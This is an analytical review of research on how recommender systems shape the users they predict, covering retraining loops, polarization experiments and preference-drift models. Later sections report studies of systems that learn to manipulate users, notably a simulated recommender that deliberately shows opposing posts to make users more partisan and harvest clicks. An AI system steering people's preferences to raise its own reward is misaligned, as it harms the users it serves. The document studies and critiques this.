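| Round of retraining | Prediction | Actual probability of reacting | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
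| 2 | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.295 | 0.211 |
| After many rounds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Each new model fits the latest data better than the old one, but deploying it changes the user and raises the error. At the stable prediction of 0.5, her reactions are as unpredictable as a coin toss. A prediction of either 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.10.

With a prediction of 0 she reacts to 10 percent of hostile posts, and with a prediction of 1 she reacts to 90 percent. Both predictions have the same performative risk because it measures only error. A company that minimized performative risk directly instead of retraining would therefore still have to decide what kind of influence on its users is acceptable.

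### Predictions that pass every test and explain nothing

Researchers often judge predicted probabilities by calibration. If a system predicts a 50 percent chance of a reaction for many posts, about half of those posts should get one. Stricter tests check this separately for different kinds of users. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that algorithms can efficiently find predictions that pass large collections of such tests, even if people respond to the predictions in sudden jumps, but that these predictions can be nearly useless.

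His example has a yes-or-no outcome and no information that distinguishes one person from another. If the prediction q is 0.5 or less, the probability of a "yes" is q + 0.01. If q is above 0.5, the probability is q − 0.01. Any single prediction is therefore off by 0.01. But if a forecaster chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, the errors cancel out, and any test that varies smoothly with the prediction finds almost no difference between the predictions and the outcomes.

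These predictions have a squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, and explain none of the variation in outcomes. A forecaster could cut the error to 0.01 by predicting 0, which would make a "yes" almost impossible, or by predicting 1, which would make it almost certain.

Accurate predictions on logged data therefore do not show that a system left its users unchanged, or that another system would have predicted them less well. They also do not show how the same users would react to a different feed. In the first illustration, a model trained while the prediction stood at 0.6 would predict that the user reacts to 60 percent of hostile posts, but she would react to 30 percent if the platform stopped promoting them.

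This adds to the inversion problem that Kleinberg and colleagues described, in which a platform has to infer what people want from what they do. Even a platform that solved it would learn what a user wants now, after months of using the feed, but not what she wanted at the start.

### How to estimate a system's influence

In the illustration, a researcher could measure the system's influence from early records. The prediction rose from 0 to 0.3 and her reaction rate rose from 30 to 45 percent, so the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.5. But on a real platform, an election or a war might have begun during that time and also changed her reactions.

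Comparing different users at the same moment creates another problem. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies what researchers can learn from a log of each person's characteristics, the system's prediction and the outcome. If the system always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, researchers generally cannot use the log to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the characteristics. Young men who follow three partisan accounts may react often because of who they are, or because the system always shows them more hostile posts.

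Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified conditions that make the separation possible. The simplest is some randomness in the predictions, so that similar people get different ones. Predictions that come in steps can also help. If a system sorts users into "likely" and "unlikely" to react, two people near the boundary may be almost identical and still get different feeds. A very flexible model may also provide useful variation if its predictions vary in more complicated ways than people's behaviour does. All of these require the platform to record its predictions along with the reactions.

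*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a direct test, in which researchers randomly change the predictions and check whether the outcomes change. Suppose a platform raises its prediction from 0.6 to 0.7 for a random half of users like the one in the first illustration. With an influence of 0.5, their reaction rate would rise from 60 to 65 percent. By a standard calculation, with one post per user, the test would need about 1,500 users in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the influence were 0.05, the rate would rise by only half a percentage point, and the test would need about 150,000 users in each half. A large platform could easily run a test that size, but outside researchers would struggle to do so.

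Researchers without access to random variation can use changes over time. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) sets out assumptions under which researchers can estimate a platform's effect on consumption from a model of how that consumption develops. The estimate depends on these assumptions, which outsiders may find hard to check. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) provides confidence regions for stable models, and these regions account for unfinished retraining. It tests them on synthetic data, partly synthetic education data and a system that chooses between language models, but not on a social media feed.

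### Estimates from real platforms

Performative power measures how much a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. It is the largest average change the platform could cause with any action from a specified set, so an experiment with one of those actions gives a lower bound. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the idea to search advertising, using an estimate by the marketing researchers Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. They found that showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per view, an increase of 21 percent.

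In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the same kind of power for search engines. Without the search companies' help, they used a browser extension to rearrange search results at random and estimate how the arrangement affected tens of thousands of clicks.

These experiments show that ranking changes what people click, but a click on the top result doesn't mean someone's taste has changed. She may not have looked any further. If the platform restored the old order, her clicks might return to normal immediately.

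*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) traces more of the feedback loop, using an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 who had the normal ranking.

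The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent during the campaign, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the campaign revealed an existing taste for celebrity content. In their account, the system had shown some users too little of it, so they had few chances to react, and without those reactions the system didn't show them more. The campaign produced new reactions, and the recommender changed their feeds in response.

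On this account, the system had underestimated users' interest in celebrity videos and had not changed their tastes. But the same results could occur if the videos created some of that interest. Luo and colleagues' model predicts larger effects where the system had more to learn about a user. A model in which exposure creates tastes could predict a similar pattern, since people new to celebrity videos could develop more new interest in them. The experiment is good evidence that a brief change in a feed can alter later recommendations. It is weaker evidence about whether the preference existed beforehand, and it did not involve hostility between groups.

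### The missing estimate for group hostility

Researchers have hardly measured ε for hostile posts. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts and Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile ones up or down. Neither team estimated how much a higher predicted reaction to hostile posts changes a user's actual reaction to the next one.

A single value of ε might also be misleading. It is an upper limit that must hold for every pair of models, so an average effect from one experiment could be far below it. Rankings can also make the limit very large. If users read only ten posts, a tiny increase in a prediction may lift a post from eleventh place to tenth, where users see it. Perdomo notes a similar problem in schools, where counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a cutoff. The convergence theorem also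 requires the loss to have a simple bowl shape as a function of the model's parameters, which is generally not the case for large neural networks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity through a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

The standard theory also leaves out people's histories. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it treats people as responding to each model as if it were the first one deployed. In the first illustration, the user's reaction rate would drop from 60 to 30 percent as soon as the prediction returned to 0. Real users keep their habits and the accounts they follow, as people in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues did after switching off X's algorithm.

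This affects how researchers should read short experiments. Suppose the user's reaction rate moves only a fifth of the way towards its new level each month. One month after the system stops promoting hostile posts, her rate has fallen from 60 to 54 percent. A researcher who stopped there would attribute 6 percentage points of her original rate to the system, when the true figure is 30. Some extensions of the theory allow for such delays, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report one in which retraining still converges under suitable conditions. But researchers would need to know how quickly people's reactions change, which requires following the same users for much longer than a few weeks.

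## Does repeated ranking and reaction drive audiences apart?

Experiments on real feeds usually change the ranking once and measure what follows. On a working platform, each person's reactions change what others see next, so small differences could build up over many rounds. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news page that works this way. Their study is the closest researchers have come to testing this feedback loop while it runs.

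### A news page that changes with every click

The page lists ten articles about one event, two from each of five political positions: extreme left (−2), moderate left (−1), centre (0), moderate right (1) and extreme right (2). A reader picks one article, then says whether they would like or share it on social media. The page adds points to that article's popularity, reorders the list and shows it to the next reader.

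The model assumes that readers click more on articles near the top, prefer articles that match their own position, and like and share more often if they hold extreme views. The researchers tested these assumptions in 2025 on 432 Americans, who saw randomly ordered lists of articles about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

The results supported all three assumptions. An article got about 9 percent more clicks than an identical one ranked one place lower, so an article at the top would get about 2.2 times as many clicks (1.09⁹) as the same article in tenth place. Compared with chance, readers with extreme views chose articles from their own position about 1.5 times as often, and centrists about twice as often. After clicking, about half of the readers with extreme views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 percent of other readers.

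The ranking has two settings. The reward η (eta) is the bonus for a like or share, and λ (lambda) is the degree of personalization. The page keeps separate lists for left, centre and right readers, and each click adds points to the article on each list:

points = (1 + ηh)(1 − λd)

Here h is 1 if the reader would like or share the article and 0 if not, and d is 1 if the reader is outside the group the list is meant for and 0 if not. All three lists are the same when λ is 0, and each list depends only on what its own group does when λ is 1.

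Suppose everyone sees the same list. Ten readers with extreme views click on one article and five of them like it, while twelve centrists click on another and four of them like it. If each click adds one point and likes add none, the centrists' article leads by 12 points to 10. If each like adds 100 points (η = 100), the first article leads by 510 to 412, although fewer people clicked on it.

D'Ignazi and colleagues simulated 250 readers at a time, running each combination of settings 1,000 times. Raising either setting moved the average clicked article further from the centre and the clicks of left and right readers further apart. Personalization had the larger effect on this gap.

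### Testing the ranking on real readers

The researchers then recruited 1,534 people to use the page under two of these combinations. The neutral ranking had no personalization and no reward for likes and shares (λ = 0, η = 0), while the engagement ranking had both at their maximum (λ = 1, η = 100). Each topic was run three independent times under each ranking, with about 250 readers per run. The table shows the average position of articles in the resulting lists, where 1 is the top.

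| Ranking and readers | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, all readers | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Engagement, left readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Engagement, centre readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Engagement, right readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Under the engagement ranking, left and right readers clicked about 20 percent more on extreme articles from their own side and about 15 to 20 percent less on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. The clicked articles were more extreme for all four topics, though the difference was not significant for climate change. The distance between left and right readers grew for every topic except gender policies.

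The experiment shows that a loop between ranking and clicks can drive reading habits apart even if exposure doesn't change anyone's preferences, because early readers change the list that later readers see. For readers on the right, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Each higher place multiplied an article's weight in readers' choices by 1.09, so that rise alone would give each of these articles nearly 50 percent more weight. Participants saw only one list per topic and stated their position on the topic before seeing it. The researchers measured what people chose to read, but not what they believed afterwards.

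The neutral ranking also learned from clicks, and it moved centrist articles up to an average position of 2.4, compared with 5.5 in a random order. Some of the 20 percent difference may therefore come from the neutral ranking drawing readers towards the centre. The experiment also changed personalization and the reward together, so their separate effects can be estimated only from the simulations. The simulations predicted the human results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88 across the eight combinations of topic and ranking.

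Statistical certainty is harder to judge because readers of the same list influence each other through the ranking, so their clicks are not independent. Three runs per topic are too few for a test that treats each run as one observation. The pattern of significant results stayed the same when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

The label "extreme" is also strong for some of these articles. The researchers took each article's position from its outlet's rating on the site Ground News and counted outlets rated simply "Left" or "Right" as extreme. Readers often judged articles labeled extreme to be moderate. The study did not measure hostility either, so its results apply to partisan news, not to attacks on the other side.

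The loop might be stronger on a real platform, where people can see how popular a post is. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,480 choices by 370 people on a similar page. For 204 of them, the page showed randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares. Articles with the most likes received 21 percent of clicks, compared with 7.2 percent for those with the fewest. Position mattered somewhat less, with the top article receiving 17.8 percent of clicks and the bottom one 7.8 percent. An early burst of likes could therefore both move an article up the list and make it more attractive wherever it appears. The effect may be smaller with ordinary numbers, though, because the researchers exaggerated the differences to make them noticeable.

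### The economic model behind the experiment

The experiment builds on a theory that Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio set out in *Ranking for engagement* (2026). Germano and Gómez also worked on the experiment, so the two are not independent. In the theory, people like or share only articles close to their own view, and those further from the centre do so more often. In the simplest version, the chance that someone is willing to like or share is

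a = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the person's distance from the centre in standard deviations. Someone exactly at the centre never likes or shares anything. The chance is 39 percent at one standard deviation and 86 percent at two.

Germano and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, a larger reward for likes and shares increases engagement, polarization and misinformation. Personalization increases polarization further. A platform that profits from engagement therefore has an incentive to set a large reward, and they consider a tax on likes and shares to weaken that incentive.

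The misinformation result depends on the model's assumption that everyone receives a noisy signal of the truth and that these signals centre on the correct answer, so an article far from the middle of opinion is also far from the truth. This assumption may be reasonable for a question such as how many people a vaccine harms, but it makes less sense for a dispute about values or a question that most people get wrong. The polarization result doesn't require the centre to be correct.

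Germano and colleagues also looked for effects of Facebook's 2018 ranking change in surveys from Italy and the United States. After 2018, ideological extremism and affective polarization increased more among people who used Facebook or formed their opinions online than among people who did not. The theory predicts this difference, but the comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Italy held a national election in March 2018, and a heated campaign could have a larger effect on people who follow politics online.

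### Preferences that follow the feed

Readers keep the same political position throughout both of these models. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) let preferences move. They describe a user's preferences as a list of numbers, p, and an item's content as another list, q. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives p·q, which measures how much the user likes the item, from −1 to 1. After the user sees the item, her preferences become

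p_new = p + s(p·q)q

where s sets the size of the step. The model then rescales p_new so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1.

For example, let the first number be support for a political party and the second an interest in gardening. A user with preferences (0.2, 0.98) cares mostly about gardening and leans slightly towards the party. The system shows her a post promoting the party, with content (1, 0), so p·q is 0.2. If s is 0.1, her support rises by 0.02 to 0.22. She now likes such posts a little more, so the next one moves her a little further. Another user starts at −0.2 and sees the same posts:

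| Posts seen | User who leans towards the party | User who leans against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| 20 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 30 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

The rule assumes biased assimilation, meaning that people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, so identical posts drive these two users to opposite ends. The rescaling also lowers the first user's interest in gardening from 0.98 to 0.27, although nothing has put her off it, because she can't gain one interest without losing some of another.

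If a system personalizes its recommendations by showing each user only items she already likes, she moves towards those items instead of towards one of two poles. With many users and few items, people who began with different tastes end up with the same ones, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They also found that a system can keep a user's preferences nearly unchanged by showing a weighted random mix of items, provided that her initial preferences are known and the available items are varied enough. Always showing the closest match does not prevent drift, because her preferences still move towards that item.

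In practice, a system may change people's preferences while it is learning them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a recommender designed as if tastes were fixed, while its users drift towards whatever it recommends. The recommender can polarize users if it mostly repeats what has worked before and rarely tries anything else. Under some conditions it still learns their preferences correctly, but these may differ from the preferences they started with, as with a performatively stable model.

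### When creators change too

Creators also respond to their audiences, as political parties did when they adapted to Facebook's 2018 ranking. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) adds creators to the model. In this model, users move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, while creators move towards users who like their work and away from those who don't.

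Lin and colleagues proved that such a system almost always ends with all users and creators either gathered around one position or split into two groups with exactly opposite positions. The proof assumes that every creator has some chance of reaching every user and that creators change slowly enough relative to users. It shows that, from almost any starting point, some finite series of recommendations leads to one of these outcomes. Since that series always has some chance of occurring, and the system can't leave either outcome after reaching it, the system must eventually reach one.

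"Eventually" could be a very long time. If there are 100 users and each recommendation has a 1 percent chance, the chance of making one specific set of recommendations to all of them in a single round is 10 to the power of −200. Convergence could be much faster, since many other routes may lead to the same result. Polarization also appeared in the researchers' simulations. But the theorem gives no rate, so we can't use it to predict what would happen to a platform within a decade.

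The theorem implies that showing people random content now and then can make a platform less diverse, because it gives every creator a chance to reach every user, which is the condition that leads to one or two groups. Limiting each user to her closest matches can preserve more variety across the platform, though each user sees a narrow range. With 100 creators and a limit of ten per user, for example, the system can stay divided into ten groups.

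De Pasquale and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about random content. They simulated 100 users over 30 steps, using the simple rule in which opinions always move towards whatever the system shows. Adding more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. They suggest that a system could lose less engagement by choosing items that offer a different viewpoint but match the user's tastes in other ways.

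The two models differ on how people react to content they dislike. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that it attracts people slightly, pulling them back towards the middle, while Lin and colleagues assume that it repels them, pushing them further out. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, which supports repulsion in at least some cases. A polite argument and an insult may well have different effects, but neither model distinguishes between them.

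### How much of the polarization comes from the assumptions?

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that modellers should start from documented psychological effects, and then check whether the resulting predictions are plausible. They give three examples, which lead to very different behaviour:

- Mere exposure makes people like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, people's ratings of a product's proportions rose by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each additional viewing. A recommender that keeps showing the same item pulls the user all the way to it, while one that varies its choices leaves her preferences wandering.
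- Operant conditioning makes people seek more of what turns out better than expected and less of what disappoints. In the simulations, users become keener on an item until their expectations catch up, then get bored and lose interest, so their preferences swing back and forth.
- Hedonic adaptation returns people to their usual level of satisfaction. In one study, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and a minute into it. In the model, preferences drift back to a fixed baseline whatever the system shows.

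The experiments behind these effects used things like product pictures and songs, and Curmei and colleagues didn't fit their models to data from a working recommender. They also acknowledge that they found no psychological evidence for the swings in their second model. Still, the comparison shows how much a model's results depend on the rule the modeller chooses.

The simple rule De Pasquale and colleagues use is mathematically the same as mere exposure. It drives people to the extremes because their system shows only the most extreme content, 0 or 1. The table shows where two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 end up, on average, if each item moves them a small step and one assumption changes at a time.

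| Assumption | User who starts at 0.52 | User who starts at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| The system shows only 0 or 1, whichever is on the user's side | 1 | 0 |
| One item in five is random | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Users are also drawn back, equally strongly, to their starting opinion | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| The system can also show 0.5 and picks the closest match | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the users end up agreeing, even though the system still shows them items they already lean towards. The outcome also depends on how engagement is measured. For their simulation, De Pasquale and colleagues assume that engagement is proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the item's stance. Taken literally, this means that a user at 0 who sees an item at 0 doesn't engage at all. A system that maximized engagement under this measure would show everybody items at 1, and all users would converge on 1.

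In more detailed simulations, polarization also depends on what people can see. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates an endless video feed that responds to likes, dislikes and viewing time. A population that started out neutral was more likely to polarize, while one that was already polarized did not become more so. Neutral videos reduced polarization when there were few stances to choose from. Promoting videos that were popular with all users also reduced it, which fits D'Ignazi and colleagues' finding that polarization is lower when the two sides share a ranking.

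Curmei and colleagues point out that audits of real platforms had not found the strong extremism that many models predict. They also criticize models in which a person's interest in a topic grows without limit. The experiments on X allow a rough check of the simple rule. Piccardi and colleagues found that about four extra hostile posts a day for a week lowered people's ratings of the other party's supporters by about 2.5 degrees. If a user starts at 30 degrees and each post moves her rating a fixed fraction of the way to zero, that fraction would have to be about 0.3 percent. Four posts a day would then lower her rating by about 14 degrees in seven weeks, and to almost zero within a year.

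Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization after about seven weeks on X's ranked feed. This doesn't refute the rule outright, because nobody knows how many hostile posts the switch added to participants' feeds. But people who have used social media for years do not generally rate their opponents at zero, so something must counteract the decline, whether friendlier posts, boredom or a return to their usual feelings. In a model that includes such a force, the effect levels off and then fades when the feed changes, instead of growing until everyone is at an extreme.

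An effect that fades from people's opinions could still last in which accounts they follow. *Segregation Before Polarization* by Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulates 500 users who can unfollow people they disagree with and follow authors the system recommends. When the system recommended posts close to each user's opinion, the network tended to split into like-minded groups before opinions moved apart. When it recommended accounts with many shared connections, opinions more often moved apart first. An early survey of opinions could therefore miss a split already visible in whom people follow.

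This result also depends on the simulation's rule that users ignore any post more than 0.45 away from their own opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, except when deciding whom to unfollow. Under this rule, an insult from the other side can't make anyone angrier or more loyal to their own group.

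## When does a system benefit from shifting its users' preferences?

In most models of opinion drift, the recommender shows people what they already like, and their opinions move as a by-product. A system can also gain from moving opinions, in which case training favours some recommendations because of how they change people. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) offers a way to tell the two apart. Any change in users is a by-product if training would have produced the same recommendations even if these had no effect on users' later preferences. Otherwise, the training objective has rewarded the change.

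Whether a system benefits from shifting its users' preferences depends largely on its horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts reactions. Suppose a user reacts to 10 percent of ordinary posts and 6 percent of partisan ones, but seeing ten partisan posts would make her a stronger partisan who reacts to 15 percent of partisan posts. A system that counts only the reaction to the next post gains nothing by showing her the first partisan post, because she is more likely to react to an ordinary one. Showing her ten partisan posts instead of ordinary ones loses 0.4 reactions on average, but each partisan post after that gains 0.05, so eight more make up the loss. A system that counts every reaction over several months and thousands of posts therefore gets a much higher score by making her more partisan.

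In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return from the second to the first. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, the switch is always worthwhile for the system over a long enough horizon.

The incentive therefore exists only if some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Strong partisans' preferences may be an example. In the news experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, readers with extreme views were more willing than others to like or share what they clicked on. But the experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show that a moderate who became a partisan would react as often as existing partisans.

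A short horizon removes this incentive but not every harmful effect. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust in the platform later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead keeps showing it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Similarly, if hostile posts eventually drive people off a platform, a system with a long horizon would benefit from showing fewer of them.

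### How selection can bring the incentive back

Even a system that learns only from immediate reactions can come to favour changing its users, depending on how its developers choose between versions of it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. They say that an incentive for such a shift is present if the shift would improve the system's performance, and hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training.

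In one test of this, a program played a simple game in which it repeatedly chose to "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting raised the current reward by half a point but lowered the next one by one point. The training counted only the current reward, so the program should have learned to defect, and with the basic training method it almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had cooperated on the previous step had higher rewards when the outer loop compared them, so cooperation spread. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each copy still learned only from immediate rewards.

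They also built a toy news recommender that predicts clicks and chooses the top article. Seeing a topic at the top increases a simulated user's interest in it, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. But the extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60 percent accurate. At low accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop changed users less than those without it.

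The experiment shows that selection can enlarge an effect of exposure where one exists. It doesn't show that real users would respond this way, because the researchers wrote that effect into the simulation. They proposed rotating the copies through separate environments, so that no copy benefits from changes it has caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Companies also choose between versions of their ranking systems. If a platform tests several versions for two months and keeps the one with the most engagement in the final week, it may be choosing the version that changed its users the most. The selection would work much as it did in the study by Krueger and colleagues, though they didn't examine company tests.

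### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a long-horizon recommender on political content. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. One of the five types of user, "strong left", started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds.

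The simulation had one rule for how users changed. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on posts from her own side was multiplied by a random factor that averaged above 1, with the chance capped at 75 percent. The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action.

The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mainly centrist and left-wing posts, and their reactions revealed which side they were on. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which strengthened their preference for the left. For the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It also used the same strategy on types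 of user that were absent from its training.

A rough calculation shows why this gets more clicks. Suppose each opposing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 10 percent. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the first seven raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40 percent to the limit of 75 percent.

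The result depends heavily on the rule for how users' preferences change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule partly on Bail and colleagues' experiment with opposing views, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. Only opposing posts change users' preferences, the change never fades, and nobody leaves the platform because of a run of posts they dislike. Centrists can't be polarized under the rule, and the recommender showed them what they already preferred.

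A cruder policy, which chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But about three of the ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, so the cruder policy also polarized people somewhat, by accident.

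### Long-horizon recommenders in use

Some real recommenders have long horizons. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Spotify uses to recommend podcasts. It predicts whether a listener will try a show and on how many of the next 60 days she will return to it, then combines the two predictions. Waiting 60 days to judge each new show would be too slow, so the system estimates the total from the first days of listening and updates the estimate as more data arrive. Spotify tested the method for two months on hundreds of millions of users and then adopted it.

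Spotify's researchers say they want to help people form lasting listening habits, so the system rewards a change in behaviour. But a woman who discovers a podcast and returns to it every week may have found something she would always have liked. The study measured listening, not whether anyone's tastes or political views had changed. Unlike the simulated recommender, Spotify's system also doesn't plan a series of recommendations to prepare a listener for later ones.

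Slow changes in preference may be hard for a real system to exploit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) points out that data on return visits are sparse and delayed, and that any one recommendation is only partly responsible for a visit. Only about 4 percent of the low-engagement users it studied moved to sustained higher engagement. A gradual shift in someone's politics would be even harder to trace to particular posts. Selecting between whole versions of a system doesn't require tracing the shift, though, because it only involves comparing their final results.

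No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown directly that a deployed long-horizon recommender shifts its users' preferences. The experiment with celebrity sleep reminders comes fairly close, but Luo and colleagues attribute its lasting effect to an existing taste, and they didn't compare different horizons. A platform could randomly assign people to long-horizon and short-horizon versions of the same feed for several months, then compare the two groups' preferences outside the feed. This would help show whether a shift comes from the system's incentive or is a by-product.

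### Estimating preference shifts before deployment

A company might want to know how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone uses it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this from existing logs. The researchers train a model on what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences from her history and uses them to predict her next choice. The researchers then test the new recommender on a simulated user. The recommender shows her some items, the model predicts her choice, and that choice is added to her history for the next step. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how her preferences would change.

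The company then needs to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" and treat large departures from them as a warning, without trying to define harmful shifts. One baseline is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a departure. Another is how her preferences would develop if a recommender chose items at random, which they use as an approximation to having no recommender.

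They measure the distance from a baseline as

D = Σ (x·u − x·u_safe)

where x is the item the user chooses at each step, u is her preferences under the new recommender, and u_safe is her preferences under the baseline. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, x·u is how much she values the item. If a user has come to value a partisan post at 0.9 and would have valued it at 0.2 under the baseline, that step adds 0.7 to the distance. D can be negative, so it isn't a distance in the strict sense. It measures how much of the value she gets from her choices depends on her having changed.

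The penalty applies this measure during training by subtracting a third of each of the two distances from engagement. This leaves an equal mix of three scores: how much users value their choices under their current preferences, under their initial ones, and under those they would have had with random recommendations. The table shows results from a simulation where the researchers knew everyone's true preferences. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

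| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The total was 35 percent lower for the long-horizon recommender than for the short-horizon one, and 40 percent lower for the short-horizon one than for the long-horizon recommender with the penalty. The long-horizon recommender drove most users towards the same preferences. The short-horizon one pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

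These percentages partly reflect the choice of score. The penalized recommender was trained on the three measures that make up the total, so it should score well. On engagement alone, the ordinary long-horizon recommender came first, 31 percent ahead of the short-horizon one. Adding the penalty reduced its engagement by 30 percent, which a company would probably consider a large loss.

The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Simulated users became more predictable when their preferences moved into certain regions, and predictable users produced more engagement. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The simulation did not represent politics or hostility.

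On a real platform, nobody would know users' true preferences, so the team repeated the test with a model that had to learn how they change. The penalized recommender still scored much higher, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the other. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the lower total at 7.17, more than double the true value, and so greatly underestimated the harm done by the worse recommender.

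### Which preferences should count?

A penalty of this kind discourages changes in preference, but people often have good reasons to change their minds. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first because it leaves people free to respond to good arguments.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences a system should serve when its actions can change them. They start with the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the reward for an action depends on which θ is used to evaluate it.

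One of their examples is a man who hates conspiracy theories but would love them if a recommender turned him into a believer. A similar example works for partisanship. Suppose a woman starts out as a moderate. A week of a partisan feed makes her a partisan, and a week of a mixed feed makes her a moderate again. She values a week of each feed as follows:

| | Mixed feed | Partisan feed |
|---|---|---|
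| As a moderate | 2 | −1 |
| As a partisan | −1 | 3 |

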